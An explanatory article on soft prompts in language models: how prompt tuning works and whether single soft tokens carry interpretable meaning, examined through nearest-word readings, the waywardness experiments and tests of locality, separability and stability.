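# Does each token of a soft prompt have its own meaning?

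## What is a soft prompt, and how is one trained?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that steers a language model towards a task while the model's own weights stay fixed. It replaces or accompanies a written instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" Training finds vectors that push the model towards the right answers, and the model processes them as if they were the opening words of its input. Each vector is called a soft token, prompt token or virtual token, and some papers call the whole sequence a continuous prompt. Soft prompts are hard for people to read, and many attempts to interpret them examine the vectors one at a time. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how the vectors are trained.

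### From text to vectors

A language model does arithmetic on vectors, so text has to be converted to vectors first. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up each one in a table with one row per vocabulary token. The row is the token's embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers learned during the model's original training. A sentence of ten tokens enters the model as ten such lists. Adding a word to the vocabulary means adding a row to the table. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* does this for names from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the new rows aren't useful until further training gives them sensible values.

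The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer replaces the vector at every position in the text with a new one, called a hidden vector. Part of this update is attention, in which the model computes a set of weights over the positions and mixes in information from each according to its weight. In "the river bank", attention adds information about "river" to the hidden vector for "bank". In GPT-type models, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. In the first half (the encoder) of T5, a Google model used in many soft-prompt experiments, every input position uses information from every other. After the last layer, the model converts a hidden vector into a probability for each vocabulary token and uses these probabilities to produce its output one token at a time.

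The layers don't check whether an incoming vector came from the table, so they will process any list of numbers of the right length. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vocabulary is thinly scattered through the space of possible vectors, and that most of these vectors are far from any word.

### Prompt tuning step by step

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed the simplest way to find useful vectors of this kind. In the training procedure below, *e* is the number of values in one embedding and *p* is the number of soft tokens.

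1. Choose *p* and fill a *p* × *e* table with starting values. This table is the soft prompt.
2. Take a training example and look up the embeddings of its *n* tokens, which gives an *n* × *e* table. Put the soft prompt in front, so that the model receives *p* + *n* vectors.
3. Run these through the frozen model and note the probability it gives to the correct answer.
4. Compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A confident right answer has a loss near zero.
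5. Work backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to find how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would alter the loss, and move the *p* × *e* numbers a little in the direction that lowers it. Leave everything else alone.

The procedure repeats over many examples, 30,000 steps in the original experiments. In symbols, with *P* for the soft prompt, *x* for the input text, *y* for the correct answer of *k* tokens and θ for the frozen weights, training looks for the *P* that minimises

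$$-\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid P, x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid P, x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_k \mid P, x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\big]$$

averaged over the training examples. The sum runs over answer tokens only. The soft prompt and the input text affect the loss through the answer and in no other way.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used soft prompts to try to make small open models grade chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation as human annotators do. Each input consisted of 32 soft tokens followed by a scoring guide and a piece of dialogue, and the correct answer was a digit from 1 to 5 followed by an end marker. In a further test, the researchers removed the scoring guide, leaving the soft prompt as the only statement of the task. Qwen 3.5 9B then agreed with the annotators slightly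 better than before, at least when it was forced to choose among the five digits, so a few dozen vectors can specify a whole task for some models. Llama 3.1 8B, however, got worse on all three qualities.

A soft prompt has few trainable numbers compared with the model. T5-XXL has 11 billion weights, and each of its embeddings has 4,096 values, so a prompt of five soft tokens has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers. Lester and colleagues mostly used 100 soft tokens. At that length, T5-XXL scored as well on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, as a copy with all its weights retrained. Using more than 20 soft tokens brought only marginal gains.

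Harder tasks seem to need more soft tokens. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used soft prompts to give a model the skills that another copy of it had gained from reinforcement learning. On mathematics, two soft tokens recovered 51% of the improvement, 32 recovered 90%, and 256 recovered 93%. Adding more does not always help, since 512 recovered only 88%. Each soft token is a vector of 2,880 numbers, so the 256-token prompt contains 737,280.

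### What the loss leaves out

The formula above has no term for the distance between a soft token and the nearest vocabulary embedding. A vector that matches the embedding of "sentiment" and one that is far from every vocabulary embedding get the same score if they make the answers equally probable. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) gave this freedom as a reason to use continuous vectors, since they can use the points between word embeddings as well as the embeddings themselves, which are all that a prompt made of real words can use.

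The loss is a single number for the whole prompt, and it also has no term that rewards giving each soft token a separate function. When training updates the third soft token, it computes the effect of changing that vector while the others stay at their current values, so what counts as an improvement depends on what the other four already do. Five vectors with separate functions are as good a solution as five whose effects can't be separated, if both sets lead to the same answers. The model's layers also mix the vectors. In a GPT-type model, the hidden vector at the fifth soft token's position contains information from the first four, and the hidden vectors for the input words can combine information from all five.

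Researchers who want a soft prompt to be readable, or want each of its tokens to have its own task, have to add terms to the training objective. Patel and colleagues added one that penalises prompts that a language model scores as improbable English, because they concluded that readability needs an explicit incentive. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a soft prompt as a cloud of points and adds terms that control the spacing between them, but these terms do not give each point a task.

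Soft tokens could still end up with meanings of their own, because training can produce patterns that the loss never rewarded directly. The frozen model learned only from real embeddings, so it may be best able to use vectors that resemble those of words. Lester and colleagues tried starting from words for roughly this reason. Patel and colleagues are more pessimistic, because the model never learned anything about the space between embeddings, and its behaviour there may change abruptly and be hard to interpret. The training objective is compatible with both possibilities, so only measurements on trained prompts can decide between them.

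### Where the vectors start

The starting values, which Step 1 left out, matter for interpretation because a trained vector may still carry traces of them. Lester and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them.

- *Random*: every number comes from a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5. The vectors have no connection with any word.
- *Sampled vocabulary*: each soft token starts as a copy of the embedding of a token drawn from the 5,000 most common ones. It starts as a real word, but an arbitrary one.
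- *Class labels*: soft tokens start as copies of the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". If a label spans several tokens, the starting vector is their average, and once the labels run out the remaining soft tokens get sampled vocabulary.

Class labels worked best and random values worst in the smaller T5 models. At XXL size the differences vanished.

A common variant starts the soft prompt from a whole written instruction. Janusko and colleagues tokenised a one-line request to rate the reply and repeated it until it filled all 32 positions. This worked well for the Llama models, but the larger Qwen model did slightly better from random values. According to Hugging Face's *Prompt tuning*, the widely used PEFT library starts from random values unless the user supplies a text. Some researchers still start from sampled vocabulary, as Zhang and colleagues did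 in their main experiments.

Starting a soft token from a word's embedding makes the trained token harder to interpret. Suppose a token starts on the embedding of "positive", and "positive" is still its nearest vocabulary token after training. Training may have kept it there because the word helps with the task. But the vector could also have moved and changed its effect on the model entirely, without coming closer to any other word. A random start avoids this ambiguity, although random vectors can affect a model even without training. Janusko and colleagues found that untrained random vectors sometimes improved grading by models that had kept giving the same one or two scores.

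### Two neighbouring methods

Prefix tuning, Li and Liang's method, also freezes the model and learns vectors for a few extra positions, but it learns them at every layer. This gives more control than prompt tuning, which learns only the input vectors and lets the model compute the hidden vectors above them. When Li and Liang learned vectors only at the input layer, using ten positions, the quality of GPT-2's restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. They took this to mean that input vectors alone are not expressive enough. The T5-XXL results suggest that the shortfall has much to do with model size, although the tasks differed too.

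A soft token lies in the same space as the vocabulary embeddings, so we can at least find the word nearest to it. Most of a prefix lies in the hidden layers, where there is no table of words to compare it with. Findings about prefixes may not apply to soft prompts.

Machine-generated text prompts consist of real vocabulary tokens chosen by an optimiser. AutoPrompt greedily picks the tokens that most raise the probability of the right label. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts, with task accuracy as the reward. PEZ keeps a continuous vector, replaces it with the nearest token embedding to measure the loss, and uses the result to update the continuous vector. The resulting prompts are often gibberish. In experiments by Patel and colleagues, RLPrompt reached 81% accuracy on film-review sentiment with the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly".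 With a small added reward for natural English, it produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%. These prompts are opaque even though every item in them is a dictionary word with its own meaning, so the position of soft tokens between words cannot be the only reason optimised prompts are hard to read.

### Current uses

Soft prompts are one of several ways to adapt a model by training few parameters, and not the most powerful. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* advises users to try a written prompt first, then a learned one, and then methods that add trainable parts inside the model if that falls short. The best known of these methods is LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the layers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts models that process images as well as text, explains that a soft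 prompt is less powerful because the training signal has to travel back through every frozen layer before it reaches anything it can change. However, Zhang and colleagues found little difference on one mathematics task, where a soft prompt achieved 96.1% of the available improvement and a LoRA of similar size achieved 95.7%.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, list text classification, relation extraction and drug discovery among the applications of soft prompts. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses learned prefixes to widen the range of solutions a model tries during reinforcement learning. For safety testing, *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* proposes using them to gauge how accessible a worrying behaviour is in a model, on the grounds that different behaviours tend to need different numbers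 of soft tokens to bring them out.

In the most ambitious recent use, Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts that recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 settings across mathematics, coding and agent tasks. They also trained four prompts separately, for mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and joined them end to end. This raised the frozen model's average score across the four domains from 50.4 to 67.8, slightly above the average of the four specialist models (66.6). Whole prompts can evidently work as modules, but even their contributions overlap, since removing the mathematics prompt also lowered the science score by 6.5 points.

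## What does it mean to say that each token has its own meaning?

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) objects that earlier attempts to interpret soft prompts rely on every token having "an individual interpretable meaning", and that this need not be true. This is the clearest statement of the assumption. The paper makes this objection in one sentence, after a better-supported one about waywardness (a soft prompt can solve a task while its nearest words describe something unrelated).

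The paper states this objection but doesn't test it. Ramati and colleagues get a model to describe a soft prompt by copying the hidden vectors of all its tokens into another run at once. A good description therefore shows that the tokens together carry the task, but not what any one of them carries. Longer prompts gave better descriptions, and Ramati and colleagues suggest that this is because the model packs fewer features into each token. So they seem to accept that single tokens contain something, but they doubt that a person can interpret it one token at a time.

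### An assumption built into the methods

Hardly anyone has argued for the assumption. It mostly comes in through the choice of method. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, wrote down the usual procedure, which is the nearest-word reading. With $s_i$ for the $i$-th soft token and $E_w$ for the embedding of vocabulary token $w$, it is

$$\text{word}_i = \arg\max_w \; E_w \cdot s_i$$

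The procedure multiplies the soft token with each vocabulary embedding, number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the vocabulary token with the highest total. Only $s_i$ appears in the formula, so the reading of the third soft token can't depend on the second. The procedure also outputs exactly one word per vector, whether or not the task divides into that many parts. Khashabi and colleagues used it to show how badly it can mislead, so their use of it doesn't mean they trusted its readings.

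In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023) dropped the idea that a soft token corresponds to a single word. They instead approximated each soft token with a weighted mixture of word embeddings. In a prompt for judging film reviews, the words with the largest weights for one token were "quality", "drama" and "dark". This method allows a token to combine several words, but it still produces one list of weights per token and cannot represent content that belongs to two tokens jointly.

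Researchers have the same habit with models that match images with text. *PRE* (2023) lists the word nearest to each of four learned vectors. For a set of flower photographs, the words are "bag", "paint", "pup" and "pray". *PRE* acknowledges that most such words are difficult to interpret, but finds an emphasis on "wild" and "mountain" surroundings in the words for a set of pet pictures.

Lester and colleagues came closest to asserting that each token has its own meaning. They found that the five nearest words to a soft token tend to be related, as with "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and concluded that soft prompts learn "word-like" representations. But they also noticed that several tokens of a long prompt often share the same nearest words. They suggested that either the prompt had more tokens than necessary or the model had difficulty localising information to a specific position.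 The second explanation is close to the opposite of each token having its own meaning.

### Four claims in one

"Each token has its own meaning" combines four claims that can be true or false separately. The literature has no agreed way to divide them, and the names used below are not standard. All four concern a soft token in one particular frozen model.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
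|---|---|---|
| Readable | A short text or a concept says what the vector stands for. | No short description predicts what the token does to the model's answers. |
| Local | The vector alone fixes this meaning, whatever the other soft tokens are. | The same vector does something different when the other soft tokens change. |
| Separable | The effects of the single tokens are enough to work out the effect of the whole prompt. | Tokens tested singly give a wrong prediction for the tokens together. |
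| Stable | The meaning holds across inputs, positions and prompts. | The token does one thing in some of these settings and something else in others. |

A vector can be readable without being near any word. A speech adapter is a network that turns recorded speech into input for a language model. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) examined the vectors that one produced from 200 recordings of intelligible speech. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between these vectors and their nearest vocabulary tokens it was only 0.11 to 0.14, compared with a typical 0.55 to 0.63 for real tokens.

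A description also doesn't have to work as a replacement for the soft prompt. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ramati and colleagues report a soft prompt that sorted news articles with 95% accuracy. The model described it as "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment", which correctly conveys the task and includes all four correct categories. When the model was given those words as a written prompt instead, its accuracy was 8.4%. It seems fairer to judge a description by whether it helps a person predict what the model will do.

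A prompt with a single soft token is automatically local and separable, because there are no other soft tokens to interfere. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes several such prompts, trained to help a model find objects in images. On aerial photographs of airports, one soft token raised the detection score from 4.4 to 11.4. Replacing the token with its nearest word gave a score of 6.9, so the word produced about a third of the gain. A better description of the vector may exist, but a token can be local and separable without anyone being able to say what it means.

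Conversely, a token can be readable in each prompt without being local. For example, a soft token might make a model grade replies for toxicity when one vector comes before it, and for bias when another does. In either prompt, one word correctly describes what the token does, but nobody could find that word by examining the token alone.

Separability is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Let $g(A)$ be the improvement in the model's score when it receives only soft token A, $g(B)$ the improvement with only B, and $g(A,B)$ the improvement with both. The interaction is

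$$I(A,B) = g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B)$$

If the interaction is zero, the effects simply add up. (A fixed rule other than addition would also do, as long as it predicts the joint effect.) Whether two tokens count as separable therefore depends on what we measure. Suppose that A makes the model answer with a digit and B makes it judge toxicity. They produce correct grades only together, so the interaction is large, even though each token has a plain meaning determined by its own vector. If we counted digits in the output instead of correct grades, A alone would produce the whole effect and the interaction would be zero.

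Zhang and colleagues trained four prompts separately and then joined them, which gives an example with real scores, although each prompt is a block of 256 soft tokens. On a test of instruction following, the instruction prompt alone raised the model's score by 24.0 points, and the figures they give for removing it imply that the other three together raised it by 12.8. The sum is 36.8, but all four together raised the score by only 25.7. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, since two prompts that correct the same mistakes will always gain less together than the sum of their separate gains. Still, adding up the separate effects would have badly overestimated the combined gain.

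Stability can fail in a prompt that passes the other tests, because those tests may use only one kind of input. Ju and colleagues trained soft prompts on film reviews and then attached an irrelevant sentence to each test review, such as "The food tastes delicious" after a negative review or "The food tastes unpalatable" after a positive one. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 2.5% for the prompt trained on the full dataset. If this prompt is described as "judge the film", its meaning seems to change with the input, but "react to praise or complaint about anything" fits both sets of reviews. So it's worth looking for a better description before concluding that a token's meaning is unstable. The description has to stay short, because adding a clause for every exception would make any token stable.

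Khashabi and colleagues point out that training from different random starts leads to different soft prompts for the same task. This doesn't count against stability, since two people can also word the same instruction differently. It would count against stability if nearly the same vector had different effects in two prompts, but it would also count against locality, because the vector would have different neighbours in each prompt. Changing only the input text tests stability alone.

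### Ordinary words depend on context too

Some dependence on context is not enough to show that a soft token has no meaning of its own, because words also depend on context and we still say they have meanings. "Bad" is a criticism, but "not bad" is mild praise. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money, and a language model starts with the same embedding in both cases and separates the senses through attention.

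Words fail the strict versions of some of the claims. The effect of "not bad" is not the sum of the effects of "not" and "bad", and "bank" alone does not determine which of its senses applies. But words do satisfy a weaker version, in which each word makes a limited contribution and general rules govern how other words modify it. "Bank" has a handful of senses, and the neighbouring words determine which one applies. "Not" does much the same to "bad", "cheap" and "far", so someone who has never seen the phrase "not cheap" will understand it at once.

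A defender of individual meaning can hold the weaker view that a soft token has its own meaning if it makes the same kind of contribution in many settings, after allowing for rules that also apply to other tokens. Without a test, this view is empty, because one can always say that a token means whatever it happens to do in its own prompt. A researcher could test the view by working out the token's contribution from some combinations of tokens and then predicting its effect in untried combinations, roughly as a dictionary lets people do with words.

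Soft tokens will probably do worse than words on such a test because of how they are trained. During the model's original training, the embedding of "bad" had to work in a huge number of different sentences. Ordinary prompt tuning always places a soft token among the same other soft tokens, in the same order, for one task, so nothing in the training pushes it toward a contribution that would also work elsewhere.

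Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that variety in training matters, at least for whole prompts. In half of their training examples, they placed 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated questions before the soft prompt so that it would learn to work regardless of the preceding text. Four prompts trained this way averaged 67.8 when joined, against 64.5 for prompts trained without the extra text. Reversing their order made almost no difference (67.7). But each soft token was still always trained with the same other soft tokens in its prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether single tokens also became more portable.

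### Importance and use

Deleting a soft token and measuring how much worse the model does shows how important the token is, not what it means. A token could matter a great deal only because it keeps the later tokens at the positions they had in training, in which case it may have no meaning of its own. A token with a clear meaning can also look unimportant if another token duplicates it, because the score drops sharply only when both are deleted.

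We can learn little about content even from a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed the mathematics prompt from their set of four, the average score across the four domains fell by 4.2 points, but the coding score rose by 1.9. These changes show where the prompt helped and where it interfered. To learn what it contributed to each domain, we would have to look at how the model's answers changed.

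A vector can also contain information that the model does not use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some property from a vector. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the vector, but the language model may still not use it. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the information, leave as much else as possible alone, and check whether the model's answers change.

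Ju and colleagues describe their method as similar to a probe. It chooses word weights to land close to the soft token and to favour words that affect the model's answers in the same way. To check the method, they replaced the soft tokens with the embeddings of known words and tried to recover those words. "What" got 41% of the weight in one prompt, but "cat" got only 1.3% in another, even though the vector being examined was the embedding of "cat".

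Their explanation is that "cat" does not help a model judge film reviews, so the second aim gave no guidance and only closeness was left. Closeness is a weak guide because many different mixtures of the 1,500 candidate words will come close to a vector of 768 numbers. "Cat" was certainly present in the vector, but the model probably made little use of it. The reading therefore failed as an account of what the vector contained. It was arguably right to leave "cat" out if it is taken as an account of what the model used, but the jumble of other words it gave was no better supported.

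## Do the nearest words show what a soft token means?

Nearest-word reading takes seconds and requires the soft prompt and the embedding table, but no training or second model. Patel and colleagues call a prompt scrutable if its nearest words make sense to a person, and faithful if those words capture what the prompt does. Readers can see when the words are gibberish, but they cannot tell from the words alone when a sensible sentence has nothing to do with the prompt's effect.

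### Three kinds of closeness

Even "closest" needs a definition. Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of thousands, the soft token is (2, 2), and the vocabulary has three words.

| Word | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.5, 0.5) | **1.00** | 2.12 | 2 |
| film | (2.5, 1) | 0.92 | **1.12** | 7 |
| very | (6, 0) | 0.71 | 4.47 | **12** |

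Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length, so it picks "good", which points exactly the same way as the soft token. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and it picks "film". The dot product favours long embeddings, so it picks "very", which comes last on the other two measures. For a soft token $s$ and an embedding $e$, the measures are related by

$$\lVert s-e\rVert^2=\lVert s\rVert^2-2\,s\cdot e+\lVert e\rVert^2$$

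If every embedding had the same length, only the middle term would differ from word to word, and the three measures would always agree. Real embeddings vary in length, so the measures can disagree. With the dot product, the word nearest to an embedding may not be the word it belongs to. For example, the embedding of "good" has a dot product of 0.5 with itself and 3 with the embedding of "very".

The length of the soft token can also change which word is nearest. If we multiply it by ten, to (20, 20), the nearest word by Euclidean distance changes from "film" to "very", while the nearest words by the other two measures stay the same. *Are All Models Multimodal?* found that the vectors from its speech adapters were about as long as word embeddings in two Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that length, Euclidean distance ranks words mostly as the dot product does.

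Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity and Khashabi and colleagues used the dot product, so the nearest words they report aren't strictly comparable. Neither measure is obviously right. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which the model may depend on. *Are All Models Multimodal?* replaced the embeddings of tens of thousands of words in Gemma 3 4B with vectors translated from other models. The best translation scored 77.5% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, compared with 78.7% for the untouched model. The score fell to chance when every vector kept its direction but was shrunk to length one.

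A vector can also have the right nearest word and still fail to function as that word. Two of these translations, both from Qwen3 4B, placed about 98% of the test words closest to the right word in Gemma. One was the version that scored 77.5%. The other, which could only rotate the vectors and set them to a common length, scored 53.9%, not far above guessing.

### Words around the tokens of T5

The best evidence for the nearest-word reading is still from 2021, when Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a soft token form a tight group, such as one containing "entirely" and "completely", while the words nearest to a random vector from the same space do not. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest words. About a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science, so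 they suggested that the prompt partly works by priming the model for a scientific context. They also found that a token that started as a copy of an answer label often still had that label among its nearest words after training.

The tight groups are weaker evidence than they look. "Completely" is close to "entirely" in the embedding table, so any vector near one of them will be near the other. Five related neighbours therefore mainly show that the soft token is close to some word, which one neighbour would also show. Random vectors may lack such groups only because they aren't close to any word. In Lester and colleagues' default set-up, nearly every soft token began as an exact copy of a word's embedding, so a token that barely moved during training would still have a tight group of neighbours. The same tokens before training would have made a better comparison than random vectors.

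The science words are harder to dismiss because, apart from the answer labels, the starting words were drawn at random from common vocabulary, where science words should not appear often. Training probably did move some tokens towards words that suit the data. It is less clear whether these tokens prime the model for science. Lester and colleagues wanted more investigation before drawing that conclusion, and the prompt also has to work for the other BoolQ questions, most of which are not about science.

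The same analysis also found much evidence against this reading. In sequence, the nearest words did not form an instruction or even a phrase, and apart from the persisting labels, Lester and colleagues did not find their prompts interpretable. Several tokens of a long prompt often shared the same neighbours, which they suggest could be because the prompt has spare capacity or because the model has trouble localising information to one position. Spare capacity would be less of a problem for the reading, since ten tokens near "science" could be ten copies of one readable meaning. It is also plausible, because T5-XXL gave strong results with a single soft token and gained little from 100. If the trouble is with localising information, each of the ten tokens may carry only a fragment of a meaning, and the lists of neighbours would look the same as if each carried all of it.

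### Traces of the starting point

Lester and colleagues took the persisting labels as a sign that the prompt stores the possible answers for the model to refer to. But those soft tokens may just have stayed near where they started.

Lester and colleagues also started prompts from random numbers or from sampled vocabulary, and the labels still turned up among the nearest words. In the random case, training must have moved the vectors there, which is good evidence that ordinary prompt tuning can put recognisable words into a soft prompt. But with these starting values, the labels tended to appear near several tokens at once. Starting from the labels seems to have kept each one in a single place, so the arrangement of one label per token came at least partly from the researchers' choice of starting values.

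In current models too, the words nearest to a soft token can largely reflect its starting point. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* started every soft token from the embedding of a single space. After training, the prompts helped Qwen3-VL detect objects in images, but their nearest vocabulary tokens were still close to the starting point. In one variant, the researchers left the object's name out of the written query, so the soft tokens had to supply it. The nearest words still hardly changed, but the nearest image patches (the small squares into which the model divides a picture) showed the object. These tokens had acquired recognisable content that a search through the vocabulary would have missed.

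The earlier test on airport photographs, which replaced a soft token with its nearest word, was one of nine. The average detection score across the nine datasets was 8.9 without soft tokens, 13.1 with the trained prompts, and 9.9 with the nearest vocabulary tokens in their place. The paper's main text describes this as retaining "most of the adaptation", but the nearest tokens kept about a quarter of the gain. They kept about a third on the six datasets where they helped at all, and did worse than no prompt on two others.

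Even this partial success is hard to interpret. Two of the six improvements were under one point, which the paper treats as a tie because results vary between training runs. The nearest token was also usually the space token that training had started from. Inserting a few ordinary spaces might have produced some of the same gain, and if so, the test is weak evidence of what the soft tokens had learned.

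### Far from every word

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) reported in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They warned that comparing soft prompts directly with natural language may mislead. Some word is always nearest to a soft token, however far away it is, so naming that word doesn't show whether the two are close.

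*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four soft tokens to make Gemma 3 4B behave as if it had received the instruction "Be concise." The prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. Its nearest vocabulary tokens included "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals" and a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate", all with cosine similarities of around 0.09.

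"London", with a cosine of 0.09, seems to be about as close to the soft prompt as the best match would be to a random vector. Gemma 3 4B has more than 240,000 vocabulary tokens, each with an embedding of 2,560 numbers. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2560, or 0.02, positive or negative. The largest of 240,000 such values would be about 4.5 times as big, or 0.09. This is only an approximation, because real embeddings favour some directions over others.

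*Are All Models Multimodal?* gives more detail on this separation, though for vectors from speech adapters instead of prompt tuning. The researchers mixed 12,000 speech vectors with about 164,000 word embeddings from Gemma 2 2B and found the ten nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. Only two speech vectors had any words among their neighbours, and no word had a speech vector among its neighbours. One method of transferring the speech vectors to another model made them as similar to their nearest words as real words are, but the second model still could not recognise the speech at all.

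The nearest-word reading can fail even when a soft token lies close to a word. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a small experiment with four prompts of ten soft tokens each, trained on Qwen3-VL-2B. Two prompts made the model add a pair of one-digit or two-digit numbers and two made it multiply them, with accuracy ranging from 86% to 100%. All 40 soft tokens had the same nearest vocabulary token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the nearest-word reading can't distinguish the addition prompts from the multiplication prompts.

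### Waywardness

The nearest words so far have mostly been uninformative, but Khashabi and colleagues showed that they can also form a clear text about the wrong task. Their waywardness hypothesis is that for any model, task and text, some soft prompt of the text's length has exactly that text as its nearest words and solves the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of that length. "Almost" means that the two prompts' losses differ by less than a small amount Δ, which the hypothesis doesn't specify and the experiments estimate.

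To find such prompts, they added a term to the usual training objective. With $\ell(P)$ for the ordinary loss of a soft prompt $P$, $s_i$ for its $i$-th token, $E_{w_i}$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token of the chosen text, and $p$ for the number of tokens, the new loss is

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lVert s_i-E_{w_i}\rVert^2$$

The added term pulls each soft token towards its assigned word, and γ sets the strength of the pull. At γ = 0, the method is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large γ, the prompt would just reproduce the chosen text, and accuracy would suffer. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.01. They started every prompt from the embeddings of the chosen text, including the comparison prompts trained without the pull.

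Of the 62 chosen texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from The Pile, a large collection of training text. The experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, with three training runs for each combination of text and task. The table gives the average accuracies and the overlap between the nearest words and the chosen text, all in per cent. The last two columns are from a follow-up with texts that correctly described the task.

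| Task | Accuracy, no pull | Accuracy, irrelevant text | Word overlap | Accuracy, true description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two grades) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 90.9 | 98.5 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 | 50.5 | 96.1 |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 | 90.4 | 95.7 |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 100.0 |
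| TREC (types of question) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 99.3 |

With irrelevant texts, the average overlap was about 94%, which usually means one wrong word, and accuracy fell by less than 2% of its value. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from "Fact 1 and Fact 2". Another graded film reviews about as well as usual, and its nearest words were a line of code for keeping a number within limits. TREC was the exception, with an overlap of only 86%. Khashabi and colleagues suspected that effective prompts are harder to learn for TREC.

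In one mismatch, from a prompt for SST-5, a sentence that should have ended in "passive sheep" ended in "terrible sheep". "Terrible" also replaced a comma in the prompt that resembled computer code. Both prompts were slightly more accurate than versions that matched the text perfectly. "Terrible" is a useful word for grading films, so some tokens may have moved to meaningful words where the pull towards the text was weak enough, much as Lester and colleagues' tokens moved towards answer labels. These examples are hand-picked, though, and other stray words included "GoPro" and "Messi".

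Overlap with the chosen text fell below 60% for prompts of four tokens, but it was nearly complete for prompts of 14 or more, with little loss of accuracy. So the claim that waywardness holds for prompts of any length is doubtful for short prompts, at least for GPT-2. Waywardness was greater in larger models. On SST-2, near-perfect overlap lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and by 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion.

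For the follow-up, Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true descriptions of each task. Pulling the prompts towards these descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.6% on average, about as much as pulling them towards irrelevant texts did. They took this as further evidence that soft prompts don't relate to the task being solved.

That conclusion goes too far. They measured each loss of accuracy against a prompt that had also started from the true description, so any advantage of starting there cancels out. In final accuracy, true descriptions did better than irrelevant texts on three tasks and worse on two. On TREC, prompts were hard to match to irrelevant texts but matched a true description almost perfectly. Five descriptions per task are too few to settle this, and differences in length may have affected the results. The results show that a good soft prompt doesn't need a true description, but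 they don't rule out that one sometimes helps.

### Room around each word

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness partly by geometry. A word has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors have that word as their nearest. In the two-dimensional example, the word closest to "film" is "good", 2.06 away. Any point less than half that distance (1.03) from "film" is more than 1.03 from every other word, so its nearest word is "film". These points fill a disc, but the full region is larger. The soft token at (2, 2) lies just outside the disc, and its nearest word by Euclidean distance is still "film". The same argument works in any number of dimensions and for any proper measure of distance.

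Khashabi and colleagues used the dot product for their readings, which this proof doesn't cover because the dot product isn't a proper distance. With the dot product, a word whose embedding is surrounded by the others may not be the nearest word to any vector. This made little difference in practice, since most of their prompts matched the chosen texts closely.

Vectors with the same nearest word don't all have similar effects on the model. Khashabi and colleagues used each of the 62 texts for all five tasks, so prompts with nearly the same words made the model do five different tasks. If all the vectors around "film" had similar effects, reading them as "film" would be useful even though there are infinitely many of them. Rounding to 3 is useful for the same reason, since the numbers that round to 3 are interchangeable for many purposes.

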